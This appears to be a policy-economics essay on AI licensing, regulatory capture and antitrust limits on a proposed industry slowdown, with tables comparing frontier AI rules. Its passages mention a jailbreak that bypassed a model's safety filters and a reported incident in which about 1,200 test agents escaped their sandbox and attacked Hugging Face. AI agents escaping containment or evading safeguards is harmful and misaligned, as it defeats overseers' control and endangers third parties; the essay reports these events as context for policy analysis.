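Licensing also reduces entry into an occupation. In *How Much of Barrier to Entry is Occupational Licensing?* (2019), Peter Blair and Bobby Chung compared places on either side of state borders where one state licensed an occupation and its neighbour did not. They estimated that a licence reduces the number of people in the occupation by 17 to 27 per cent.

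In *Does Regulation Affect Economic Outcomes?* (2000), Morris Kleiner and Robert Kudrle used dental examinations of new Air Force recruits to test whether people from states with stricter licensing of dentists had healthier teeth. They did not, although dental prices in those states were higher. The best counter-example is the licensing of midwives, which many states began between 1900 and 1940, when many midwives had no formal training. In *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (2020), Mark Anderson and colleagues estimate that it reduced deaths among mothers by about 7 per cent.

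A licence does most good when unlicensed work is dangerous and a modest standard removes the danger, and much less when the law only makes a demanding standard stricter. The main argument for licensing AI is that it would prevent very rare disasters, and few of these studies could detect such a benefit. The poor results they found for ordinary quality therefore don't show whether an AI licence would work.

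Control of the licensing body also matters. Practising dentists held most of the seats on North Carolina's dental board, which told people who were not dentists to stop offering cheap teeth whitening. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the board could not claim the state's immunity from antitrust law, because active members of the profession controlled it and the state did not actively supervise it. The dentists could act against competitors through a board they controlled, whereas a frontier AI developer would have to deal with officials who have no obligation to it.

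### Eighteen days in June 2026

Anthropic first experienced this on 12 June 2026. Three days earlier it had released two versions of one underlying model that is very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Claude Mythos 5 went to a few trusted partners for defensive work, and Claude Fable 5 went to the public with filters to block dangerous requests. A US executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before release, and the White House had disclaimed any mandatory licensing, as Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* points out.

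The trouble started with Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that got past Fable's filters, and told Anthropic. According to *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on 11 June during a call on another subject, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models, but the order that came the next day applied only to Anthropic's.

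The two sides disagree about what happened in between. Officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable, and one called the order "a last resort", according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, citing Politico. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had no warning that the government saw a national security threat before it received a 90-minute deadline. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. the day after Jassy's call, so 24 hours of talks would have had to begin almost immediately after the call.

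The letter told Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and those who worked for the company. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it turned the models off for everyone.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. Sacks, by then an outside adviser to the White House, gave the public explanation. He said a trusted partner had shown a jailbreak that made a "cyber weapon" usable, and that Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model* reports, citing Semafor, that officials also suspected a group linked to China had used the same method. Anthropic disputed this and said nobody in the government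 had raised it during their talks.

Anthropic answered that the method mostly consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Amazon's researchers had obtained one working demonstration of an attack, and that every other model Anthropic tested could produce the same one, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic ran those tests itself while its best products were off the market, so the results need independent confirmation. If they are right, attackers lost very little while Fable was unavailable.

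### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

The Commerce Department acted under its export regulations, which let it require a company to get a licence before sending sensitive technology abroad. An "is informed" letter imposes that requirement on a single company immediately and without public notice. The department had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that this action was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

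Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions the letter cited. One, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, concerns military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries such as Russia and China, yet the order also covered Canadians and Britons. The other, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

Neither provision settles whether anything was exported. Under the regulations, releasing technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. But a Fable user receives only answers to questions, not the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) or its source code. In 2016 the department said that merely potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could point to "distillation",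 in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers, a practice Anthropic had often accused Chinese laboratories of. Harvard Law Review still considers the theory a stretch, because the rules don't treat sharing a finished program with a foreigner as an export, even though an engineer could, with much effort, reconstruct the source code from it.

Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government and considers the legal framework at least plausible, since some of a model's answers might themselves count as controlled technology if they helped someone build tools for cyberattacks. Legion Legaltech, a company unconnected with the original dispute, sued on 23 June, and the government withdrew the order a week later.

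The department has since extended its restrictions to a related area, remote access to advanced chips. It used to advise that renting out computing power was not subject to its regulations, and it supported a bill to give it authority over remote access. In November 2026 it issued a rule anyway, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. Any company will find it hard to plan around an agency that can reinterpret its own powers in this way.

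### How the order ended

On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to give Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, eighteen days after imposing it, and Fable returned the next day. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Lutnick said his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model. An official would use the same words about a licence, although the announced policy was still voluntary.

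Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's method in more than 99 per cent of cases but also stops more harmless requests from programmers. It also promised the government early access to important new models, along with staff and computing power to help test them. The order therefore changed the company's conduct, but its effect on safety is harder to judge. The early testing could matter a great deal for later models, but the filter closed a gap that, by Anthropic's account, weaker models left open anyway. The shutdown also took a tool away from people who defend computer systems, as CEPA, a think tank, emphasises.

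### Whether a leading firm can control its licensor

Officials took away Anthropic's best models in an evening, even though investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May and it had worked with the government on testing for nearly two years. Anthropic had also filed papers to sell shares to the public, which made it more vulnerable. Bove (2026) points out in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that open conflict with the administration or the risk of another shutdown could get in the way of that sale.

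Two days before the letter, Amodei had published an essay arguing that the government should be able to block a frontier model if outside assessment found unacceptable risks. He also asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, blamed Amodei's "fear mongering" for what followed. He may be right, and if so, talking up the danger of AI is a risky way to get a friendly regulator. Reason predicts that regulation will favour the firms now in the lead, but the same article says the order against Anthropic "reeks" of personal vendetta. Both claims can be true, but a leading firm does not control officials who are pursuing a vendetta against it.

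A licensing system that keeps competitors out can still leave an incumbent worse off if it also lets officials shut down the incumbent's main product. Suppose, using invented figures, that the system would earn the incumbent an extra $200 million a year by keeping challengers out, and that a shutdown would cost it $2 billion. The incumbent is better off without the system if the system creates more than a one in ten chance of a shutdown each year. Anyone who makes the capture argument, that a company wants licensing for profit, therefore has to assume that this risk is small.

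One episode can't show how large the risk is. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, and the order was an emergency measure from an administration that disliked the company. A permanent agency that dealt with the same few developers for decades might come to side with them, as the Civil Aeronautics Board did with the airlines. But even the Board didn't side with every large airline. It kept Pan American, the leading American carrier on international routes, out of the domestic market for decades.

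Capture can also benefit different firms at different times, since discretion that hurts one incumbent can help another. Business Standard's *Amazon likely voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown* reports that an unnamed official told The Information in June that other AI companies were unlikely to face similar restrictions. But later that month, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Altman, who had asked Congress for licensing in 2023, said he didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*.

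The settlement may still help incumbents more than the shutdown hurt them. Anthropic is drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and hopes it will become a basis for industry-wide rules. The draft rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. The first criterion would help a newcomer with a weaker model, because a jailbreak of that model would add little. But a challenger near the frontier would have to meet a standard that its competitors wrote around their own products.

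Anthropic still wants the government to be able to block models, under a statute with clear criteria that apply equally to all frontier developers. Such a law would protect the company from another letter like the one it received in June. It could also protect the company from new competitors, depending on details that mattered in the older cases, such as whether the law exempts products already on sale from review and how long a newcomer has to wait for a decision.

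## When AI companies ask to slow down together

Licensing rules keep competitors out only with the help of officials, whereas companies that agree among themselves to slow down restrict competition directly. American law is much stricter about such agreements than about lobbying. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the US government to allow such an agreement.

### What Amodei proposed

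In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. AI systems were doing more and more of the work of building their successors, and he feared that this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to control the results. An incident in July also alarmed him. While OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, about 1,200 AI agents escaped their closed test environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. They did little damage, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

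Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, the kind of access an employee has. Anthropic committed to this on its own. Second, frontier developers in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Training would continue throughout, but Amodei thought that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

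Only the coordination between developers raises an antitrust problem, and Amodei admitted that parts of it were "legally challenging". He wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). According to Holland & Knight, he suggested that developers might jointly limit the computing power used in training, the way they structure training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. He preferred a law to a voluntary pact because a law would also cover companies that refuse to cooperate.

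Other heads of AI companies endorsed the idea quickly but vaguely. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reported the same day that Sam Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier development and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the full plan. Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding back releases is less reassuring than slowing development, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran mostly on a model OpenAI had never released.

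### Sacks tells them to go ahead

David Sacks answered on X on 13 September, and Townhall reprinted his post. He told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead". Their companies, he wrote, had a duopoly at the frontier in market share, revenue growth and capability, and they themselves claimed that recursive self-improvement was widening their lead. He said he would support their decision to slow down if their unreleased models were frightening enough to justify it, but that they should stop pretending to need anyone's permission.

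He said they should also stop pretending that antitrust law must be suspended "so you can form a cartel", that they need an approval process that overrides product liability, that METR is independent of Anthropic, and that evaluators must police competitors who aren't at the frontier. He denied that their motives were purely altruistic. Giving up some power for reliability was good business, he argued, because a damaging cyberattack would expose them to huge liability claims and customers already avoid unpredictable models. He granted that pacing would allow a calmer debate about regulation, and he thought China very unlikely to join. In his view, the companies would earn goodwill if they slowed down without conditions, but demanding their preferred regulations first would look like blackmail and show that the proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season stunt.

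Amodei has since answered the point about liability in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), a November essay that outlines five principles for legislation. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes him saying that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability. So he is not asking for protection from lawsuits, the request that would have made his support for audits look most suspicious.

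Two of Sacks's points are in tension. If trading power for reliability is good business, each company will do it without a cartel. Companies need a cartel only to hold back more than each would choose to alone, so evidence that they profit from some caution doesn't show that they want to collude.

His main argument is that companies that could slow down alone but don't must want something other than safety. This argument holds only if a company that sincerely wanted safety would slow down alone.

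### Why a sincere company may keep racing

In this example, two developers, A and B, must each decide whether to race or slow down. The numbers show how good each outcome is for A and then for B, counting profits and the losses each expects from accidents.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If A expects B to slow, A gets 3 by slowing too and 4 by racing. If A expects B to race, A gets 0 by slowing and 2 by racing. Racing is better for A in both cases, and B faces the same choice. So both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both slowed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

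An AI company that asks for a joint slowdown can sincerely want one and still refuse to slow down alone. We would expect an insincere company to refuse too, so the refusal isn't evidence of whether the company is sincere.

A promise to slow down doesn't solve the problem, because each company still gains by breaking it. A government could fine any company that races. The fine would have to exceed 1 to make racing worse than slowing if the other company slows, and exceed 2 if the other races. A fine of 3 would therefore be enough to make both slow down, whatever each expected the other to do.

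A weakness of the evaluators Amodei proposed is that they couldn't punish a company they found to be racing. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the industry can police itself. He objects in a newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties.

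Companies that deal with each other for years can also enforce a promise by retaliating against cheating. A company that cheats gets 4 instead of 3 this year, but if its rival finds out and goes back to racing, both get 2 instead of 3 every year after that. A company that cares enough about later years therefore does better by keeping its promise, provided the evaluators catch cheating quickly. But if recursive self-improvement is as powerful as Amodei fears, one year of secret racing could decide the contest before the rival had a chance to retaliate.

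### The same game played by a cartel

The payoff table would be the same if nobody worried about accidents. Racing would mean spending heavily on better models and cutting prices to win customers, and slowing down would mean doing less of both. If both companies slowed down, their profits would rise from 2 to 3. If only one did, it would lose its customers to the other. A member of this cartel would therefore also call for a joint slowdown while refusing to slow down alone. The game refutes Sacks's inference, but it doesn't rule out a commercial motive.

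The extra 1 for each company comes from a different source in each case. In the safety case, each company might earn 4 from its customers whether they race or slow, while its expected losses from accidents fall from 2 to 1. In the cartel case, each company's expected losses from accidents might be 1 either way, while its earnings from customers rise from 3 to 4. People outside the companies gain in the safety case because they would have suffered from the accidents too, while customers lose in the cartel case because they pay more for less.

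A real slowdown could improve safety and raise AI companies' profits at the same time. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that racing keeps AI companies unprofitable, and that pacing would let them spend less on training without fear that competitors would overtake them. OpenAI's losses grew in the second quarter of 2026 even though it reported record revenue. If two developers each cut their annual training budget from $10 billion to $7 billion, each would save $3 billion a year, even if the slower pace prevented no accidents. Customers would pay the same prices but wait longer for better models.

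The article compares the proposal to one that Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, promoted during the Great Depression. Swope wanted the government to help industries form trade associations that would keep prices high, and his plan provided much of the intellectual basis for the National Recovery Administration. The comparison is useful because Swope campaigned openly. Amodei published his proposal on his own website, which is some evidence of good faith, but businesses have also asked publicly for cartels when they thought the government would approve.

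### How an outsider could tell the difference

Prices can help distinguish a cartel from a safety agreement. A cartel has to charge more, or offer less for the same money, while a safety agreement can work without either. The price of a query isn't enough evidence, because companies that save on research may leave it unchanged. It also matters how fast models improve for the price and what the companies do with the money they save. The safety explanation is more believable if spending on safety rises as spending on capability falls, and less believable if the savings go into profit. An agreement that mentioned prices at all would be very hard to defend, since no accident of the kind Amodei describes depends on what a customer pays.

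Members of a cartel also have to worry about **new competitors**, who can take their customers by offering more. Companies in a safety agreement have no reason to limit how many others build advanced models, provided each takes the same precautions. Both groups would stop a reckless newcomer, so a better test is how they treat one that proposes a cheaper safety method and can show that it works. Companies that are cooperating on safety should welcome it. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objects that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" would be writing the rules. Giving outsiders a vote on the standards would partly answer his objection.

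How a proposed slowdown treats **companies that lag behind** may be the most revealing sign of whether it serves safety or profit. A model too weak to attack a computer network doesn't become dangerous because its developer is improving it quickly. So a safety agreement can let weaker developers catch up, whereas a cartel would lose profits if they did. If every company had to halve its pace, the leaders would stay as far ahead as they are now. Holland & Knight describes an alternative in which any model that reaches a certain capability must pass safety tests before its developer takes it further. The leaders would reach that point first and have to wait while the others closed the gap. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would let frontier developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He may only have meant that no company would lose out by being careful, but a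 rule designed to preserve the leaders' advantage would suggest a commercial motive.

**Verification** is weak evidence that an agreement to slow down is about safety, because cartel members are also tempted to cheat and need to be checked. The American Conservative notes that American railway cartels lobbied for published rates, which made it easy to catch a member that secretly undercut the others. It matters more what inspectors look at and who receives their findings. Safety inspectors need to see training runs, test results and incidents, and can report to the public or a government, whereas cartel members need to know each other's prices, customers and launch dates. Companies' treatment of evaluators so far looks more like rivalry than collusion. According to thezvi, they have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

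Finally, a cartel would gain from restricting sales of existing models, while a safety agreement can usually leave those sales alone. Amodei mainly fears systems that don't exist yet, and his plan limits how quickly companies build them. Musk's suggestion of holding back new capabilities is harder to classify. It would reduce the risk that criminals misuse a new model, but it would do nothing about accidents inside the lab, and it would still leave customers with less.

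### What competitors may not agree on

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements as automatically illegal, including those between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A joint slowdown could count as a restriction on output, since it limits how good competitors' products are and how fast they improve. Holland & Knight warns that if a court treated a slowdown as automatically illegal, a safety justification would be unlikely to change the outcome.

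The Supreme Court rejected a similar safety defence in 1978. The National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, saying that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that a defendant can't justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. AI developers would be making much the same argument if they said that competition was making them careless.

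Antitrust enforcers have also challenged agreements to hold back technology. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing equipment to reduce exhaust pollution. The carmakers had presented the arrangement as joint research in the public interest, and they settled without admitting wrongdoing. This history gives judges good reason to be wary when competitors say they are slowing down for everyone's benefit.

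Companies can still cooperate on safety in several ways:

- Each can slow down by its own decision, even if it expects its rivals to do the same, as long as they have not agreed to it.
- They can share information about cyber threats, which US antitrust authorities have said the law allows.
- They can do safety research together. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives such projects partial protection, including lower damages if the companies notify the government first, but Congress wrote it for companies that want to do research together, not for companies that want to do less of it.
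- They can lobby together for a law that slows all of them down, and then obey it.

Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, concludes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026) that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that its talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind needed no waiver. But Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* reports that the talks appear to concern cooperation on safety, not a broader agreement to slow development. A bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would protect companies that share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to take their data, but it would not cover an agreement to slow development either.

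So Sacks is right that companies need no waiver for much of what they call safety cooperation, but he is wrong if he means that they can set a common pace without one. He blurred this difference in his post when he told the two men that if they wanted to avoid superintelligence, they could simply "agree not to build it". Each company can legally decide this on its own, but if the two agree on it, they may face the kind of case that the engineers lost.

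The first such lawsuit came in less than a week. On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company), alleging that they had agreed to improve competing products more slowly. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, with no internal documents, and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that he knew he was proposing coordination, and Altman's statement two days later that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one as proof of intent. This evidence looks thin, since nobody named a limit that the companies had agreed to keep. The lawsuit does show that Amodei had reason to worry about the law, and that a promise from the administration not to prosecute wouldn't have been enough. Consumers could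 still sue for three times their losses, so protection from such suits would have to come from Congress.

The request found little sympathy in Washington. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He was giving his personal opinion, but by 7 October the administration was calling the companies' request "moat-digging", according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026), which describes the exemption they sought as broad. The exemption's breadth matters more than whether they asked for one. An exemption limited to discussing dangerous capabilities with an official present would be of little use to a cartel, but one that covered any joint decision about development would protect a cartel just as well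 as a safety agreement.

### What the leaders would lose by slowing alone

Sacks found a weakness in the two-firm game. The game gives 0 to a company that slows down alone, as if it lost everything, but a company far ahead of its competitors might lose very little. If it would still get 2.5 after slowing alone, more than the 2 it gets when both race, it should slow down even when it expects the other to race. The further ahead a company is, the less it can claim that competition forces it to race. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down.

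But Sacks treats Anthropic and OpenAI as a pair, and neither has a commanding lead over the other. A customer tired of waiting for Anthropic's next model can go to OpenAI, even if every other company is far behind. Both would have to slow down to avoid losing customers to each other. Each could slow down separately and hope the other followed, which is lawful but gives neither any assurance, or they could agree to slow down and risk a lawsuit.

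If both slowed down, they could gain only about as much time as their lead over other developers. Suppose the next developer is four months behind and keeps going at full speed while the leaders halve their pace. It catches up after eight months. In that time the leaders make four months' worth of progress, so they gain four extra months for safety work. Stopping completely would gain them the same four months, only sooner. To get the year or two that Amodei hopes for, they would need a lead that long or some way to slow the others down as well.

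The evidence on the lead is poor. The figure of four months comes from Erick Erickson, who wrote in Townhall, without giving a source, that Meta's open models trail the best closed ones by about that much. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks other companies will struggle to catch Anthropic and OpenAI, citing the two companies' revenues, benchmark scores and a recent result in mathematics. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier. The lead may also vary from task to task. In the dispute over Fable in June, Anthropic reported that a Chinese model could produce the same attack as its own best public model.

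A growing lead would help the leaders more, but Sacks's point is weaker here than it looks. He says the lead is growing because the leaders use AI to build better AI, which is what Amodei wants to limit. If they stopped, they would lose the advantage that was supposed to let them slow down without losing much. However, some competitors train their models on the output of the leaders' models, and they would have less to copy if those models stopped improving.

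A company that leads by a few months can still delay for a few weeks and stay ahead. Both companies have also paused some of their work without any agreement, so they can't use the race to excuse every risky launch. But the leading companies can't achieve a slowdown of a year or more by themselves unless they are much further ahead than anyone has shown.

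## Which developers the proposed AI rules would bind

A law can bind companies that would never join a voluntary slowdown, but it can also burden companies that pose little danger. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports a complaint from Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, about rules that cover only frontier developers. Le Pogam says those companies, which have the money for large legal teams, will end up drafting such rules and using them to keep newcomers out. To test that complaint, we need to check which developers each rule covers.

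Most of the rules measure a model by the number of arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations (FLOP), used to train it. A model at 10²⁵ FLOP took ten trillion trillion of these steps to train. Some rules also depend on the developer's revenue or spending.

Most of the American proposals appeared within a few weeks of each other. OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) on 2 June, and the House draft of the Great American AI Act followed two days later. Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework on 10 June, the same day Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government should treat frontier models as the Federal Aviation Administration treats aircraft. Part of the House draft became the FRONTIER Act in July, and on 30 November Amodei added five principles for legislation.

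| Rule | Developers covered | Main duties | Power to block release | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk tier | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and others the European Commission designates | Test models, reduce serious risks, report incidents, protect the model from theft | Yes, the Commission can restrict or recall a model | Law |
| California, SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ FLOP, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report incidents | No | Law |
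| New York, RAISE Act | Above 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million in revenue for the main duties | Similar to California's, with faster incident reports | No | Law, effective January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers | Core duties shared with California and New York | None among the shared duties | Passed in 2026, according to Amodei |
| Great American AI Act | Frontier developers above $500 million in revenue | Publish a framework and safety reports, report incidents, pass two audits a year | None reported; fines of up to $1 million a day | Draft |
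| FRONTIER Act | Above 10²⁶ FLOP, in three tiers by size | Similar to the draft's, heavier in each tier | None reported | Bill |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | The "most capable" models, with no figure | Federal evaluation before release, yearly audits, incident reports | No | Proposal |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Above 10²⁵ FLOP, and either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly AI research spending | Test for four catastrophic risks, publish reports, hire an independent evaluator | Yes, in several possible forms | Proposal |
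| Amodei, November 2026 | Frontier companies, with no figure | Risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, limits on pace | Yes, including training and internal use | Proposal |

The status of the Illinois bill is the least certain. Amodei lists it among the bills Anthropic helped to pass, but a week later *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a critique of OpenAI's plan of the same name, grouped it with "recent and pending" state laws. The rules in the last five rows don't bind anyone yet. If Congress doesn't pass the House bill before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

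Some of the proposals are weaker than their headlines suggest. OpenAI calls its proposed evaluation mandatory, but CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, could only recommend changes. If CAISI missed its deadline, a company could release its model without penalty. Khan points out that companies would then face the least restraint when CAISI was busiest. The version of New York's bill that legislators passed in June 2025 banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law does not include the ban.

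Anthropic offers lawmakers several ways to "block or deter" unsafe models and says they could start with a lighter one. In one version, the agency could act only on a specific violation, not on its own opinion of a model. Violations would include a missing report, an evaluator who lacked independence or access, or a finding by the developer or the evaluator that the model poses a significant risk of catastrophe.

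The November principles go furthest. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successors, except for safety work. Amodei also wants regulators to stop the training or release of models that pass certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. He gives no values for those levels, so it isn't yet clear exactly which companies regulators would stop.

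The waiting period might even help challengers, because Anthropic's own 14-day version applies only to new models that advance the frontier, which companies still catching up don't build. Other critics want a stricter limit. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

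### Three companies under Anthropic's framework

A well-funded start-up could afford to train a model that reaches Anthropic's computing threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Nvidia's H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for roughly $2 an hour. At those rates, a training run of that size takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million. Small companies are therefore exempt mainly because of the revenue and spending tests.

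The framework would impose no duties on a start-up that trains a model above 10²⁵ FLOP, has $40 million in revenue and spends $150 million a year on research, because the start-up meets neither financial test. A challenger that earns $600 million from AI would have the same duties as a market leader that earns $10 billion.

The framework would still cover the start-up, even with sales of $40 million, if it raised several billion dollars from investors and spent $1.2 billion a year on research. Several young AI companies have raised money on that scale before selling much.

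There are few good estimates of compliance costs. In 2025 Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute asked several chatbots how many hours a developer would need to comply with New York's bill, and their first-year estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810. At $200 an hour, that would cost between $214,000 and $562,000, which is at most about 0.1 per cent of $500 million. Chatbots' estimates are weak evidence, but they suggest that a duty to write and publish documents would not stop a company that can train a frontier model.

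Testing costs more. Khan reports that the House draft implied about $100 million a year for CAISI and counts roughly five frontier developers, or about $20 million a year each. This is a rough guide, since CAISI has other work and companies would also pay for their own staff, safeguards and delays. The table applies this estimate to the companies above, assuming they all train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

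| Company | AI revenue | AI research spending | Covered? | $20 million as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary start-up | $40 million | $150 million | No | Pays nothing |
| Heavily funded start-up | $40 million | $1.2 billion | Yes | 50% |
| Challenger | $600 million | $800 million | Yes | 3.3% |
| Market leader | $10 billion | $8 billion | Yes | 0.2% |

The heavily funded start-up pays its bills from investors' money, and $20 million is less than 2 per cent of what it spends on research, so a cost equal to 50 per cent of its revenue is less serious than it looks. The challenger has a stronger objection, because it pays a share of revenue about seventeen times as large as the leader's while competing with the leader for the same customers.

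Anthropic's framework would therefore not shut out ordinary start-ups, including nearly all of those that build products on other companies' models. It could more plausibly shut out the few that want to become frontier developers. Even for them, the direct cost seems more likely to be a disadvantage than to keep them out, unless a regulator or a shortage of qualified evaluators delays their models.

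European law is harder on small developers because it has no revenue test. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that the French start-up Mistral passed 10²⁵ FLOP with a model it released in 2024, long before its annual revenue approached $500 million. Mistral could have argued to the Commission that the model posed no systemic risk despite its size, whereas Anthropic's framework would probably not have covered the company at all. California's law falls between the two. A start-up that trains a model above 10²⁶ FLOP has to publish a basic report on each new model and report serious incidents, but the heavier duties apply only once its revenue passes $500 million.

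### Growing past the threshold

Khan describes OpenAI's proposed audits and evaluations as a "tollbooth" that start-ups face when they try to enter the frontier tier. OpenAI promises not to lock "today's industry structure into law", but nobody can check that promise because OpenAI doesn't name a threshold or say who pays.

Anthropic's figures allow an estimate of the cost of crossing the threshold. A developer whose revenue grows from $495 million to $505 million gains $10 million in revenue but, on the assumption above, takes on $20 million in costs. Ignoring its other expenses, it has to reach $515 million before it is better off than it was below the threshold. Many French firms stop hiring at 49 workers for a similar reason. But an AI company that doubles its revenue every year would get from $495 million to $515 million in about three weeks, so it would be unlikely to stop growing to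 avoid the cost. A company growing by 4 per cent a year would take about a year, and might prefer to stay below the threshold.

Lawmakers can make the jump in obligations more gradual by adding tiers. The FRONTIER Act's lightest tier covers every developer that uses more than 10²⁶ operations in training, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A "large" developer also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development, while a "very large" one has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. These figures cover the preceding 36 months. Only a very large developer would need a licensed outside organisation to judge whether its safety framework is adequate, according to the definitions in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026).

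The challenger with $600 million a year would count as a large developer if it had spent enough, and the market leader would count as a very large one. So Anthropic's framework would place a burden on the challenger that the bill would not. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Representative Scott Franklin, one of the sponsors, as saying that the bill focuses only on a "handful of companies".

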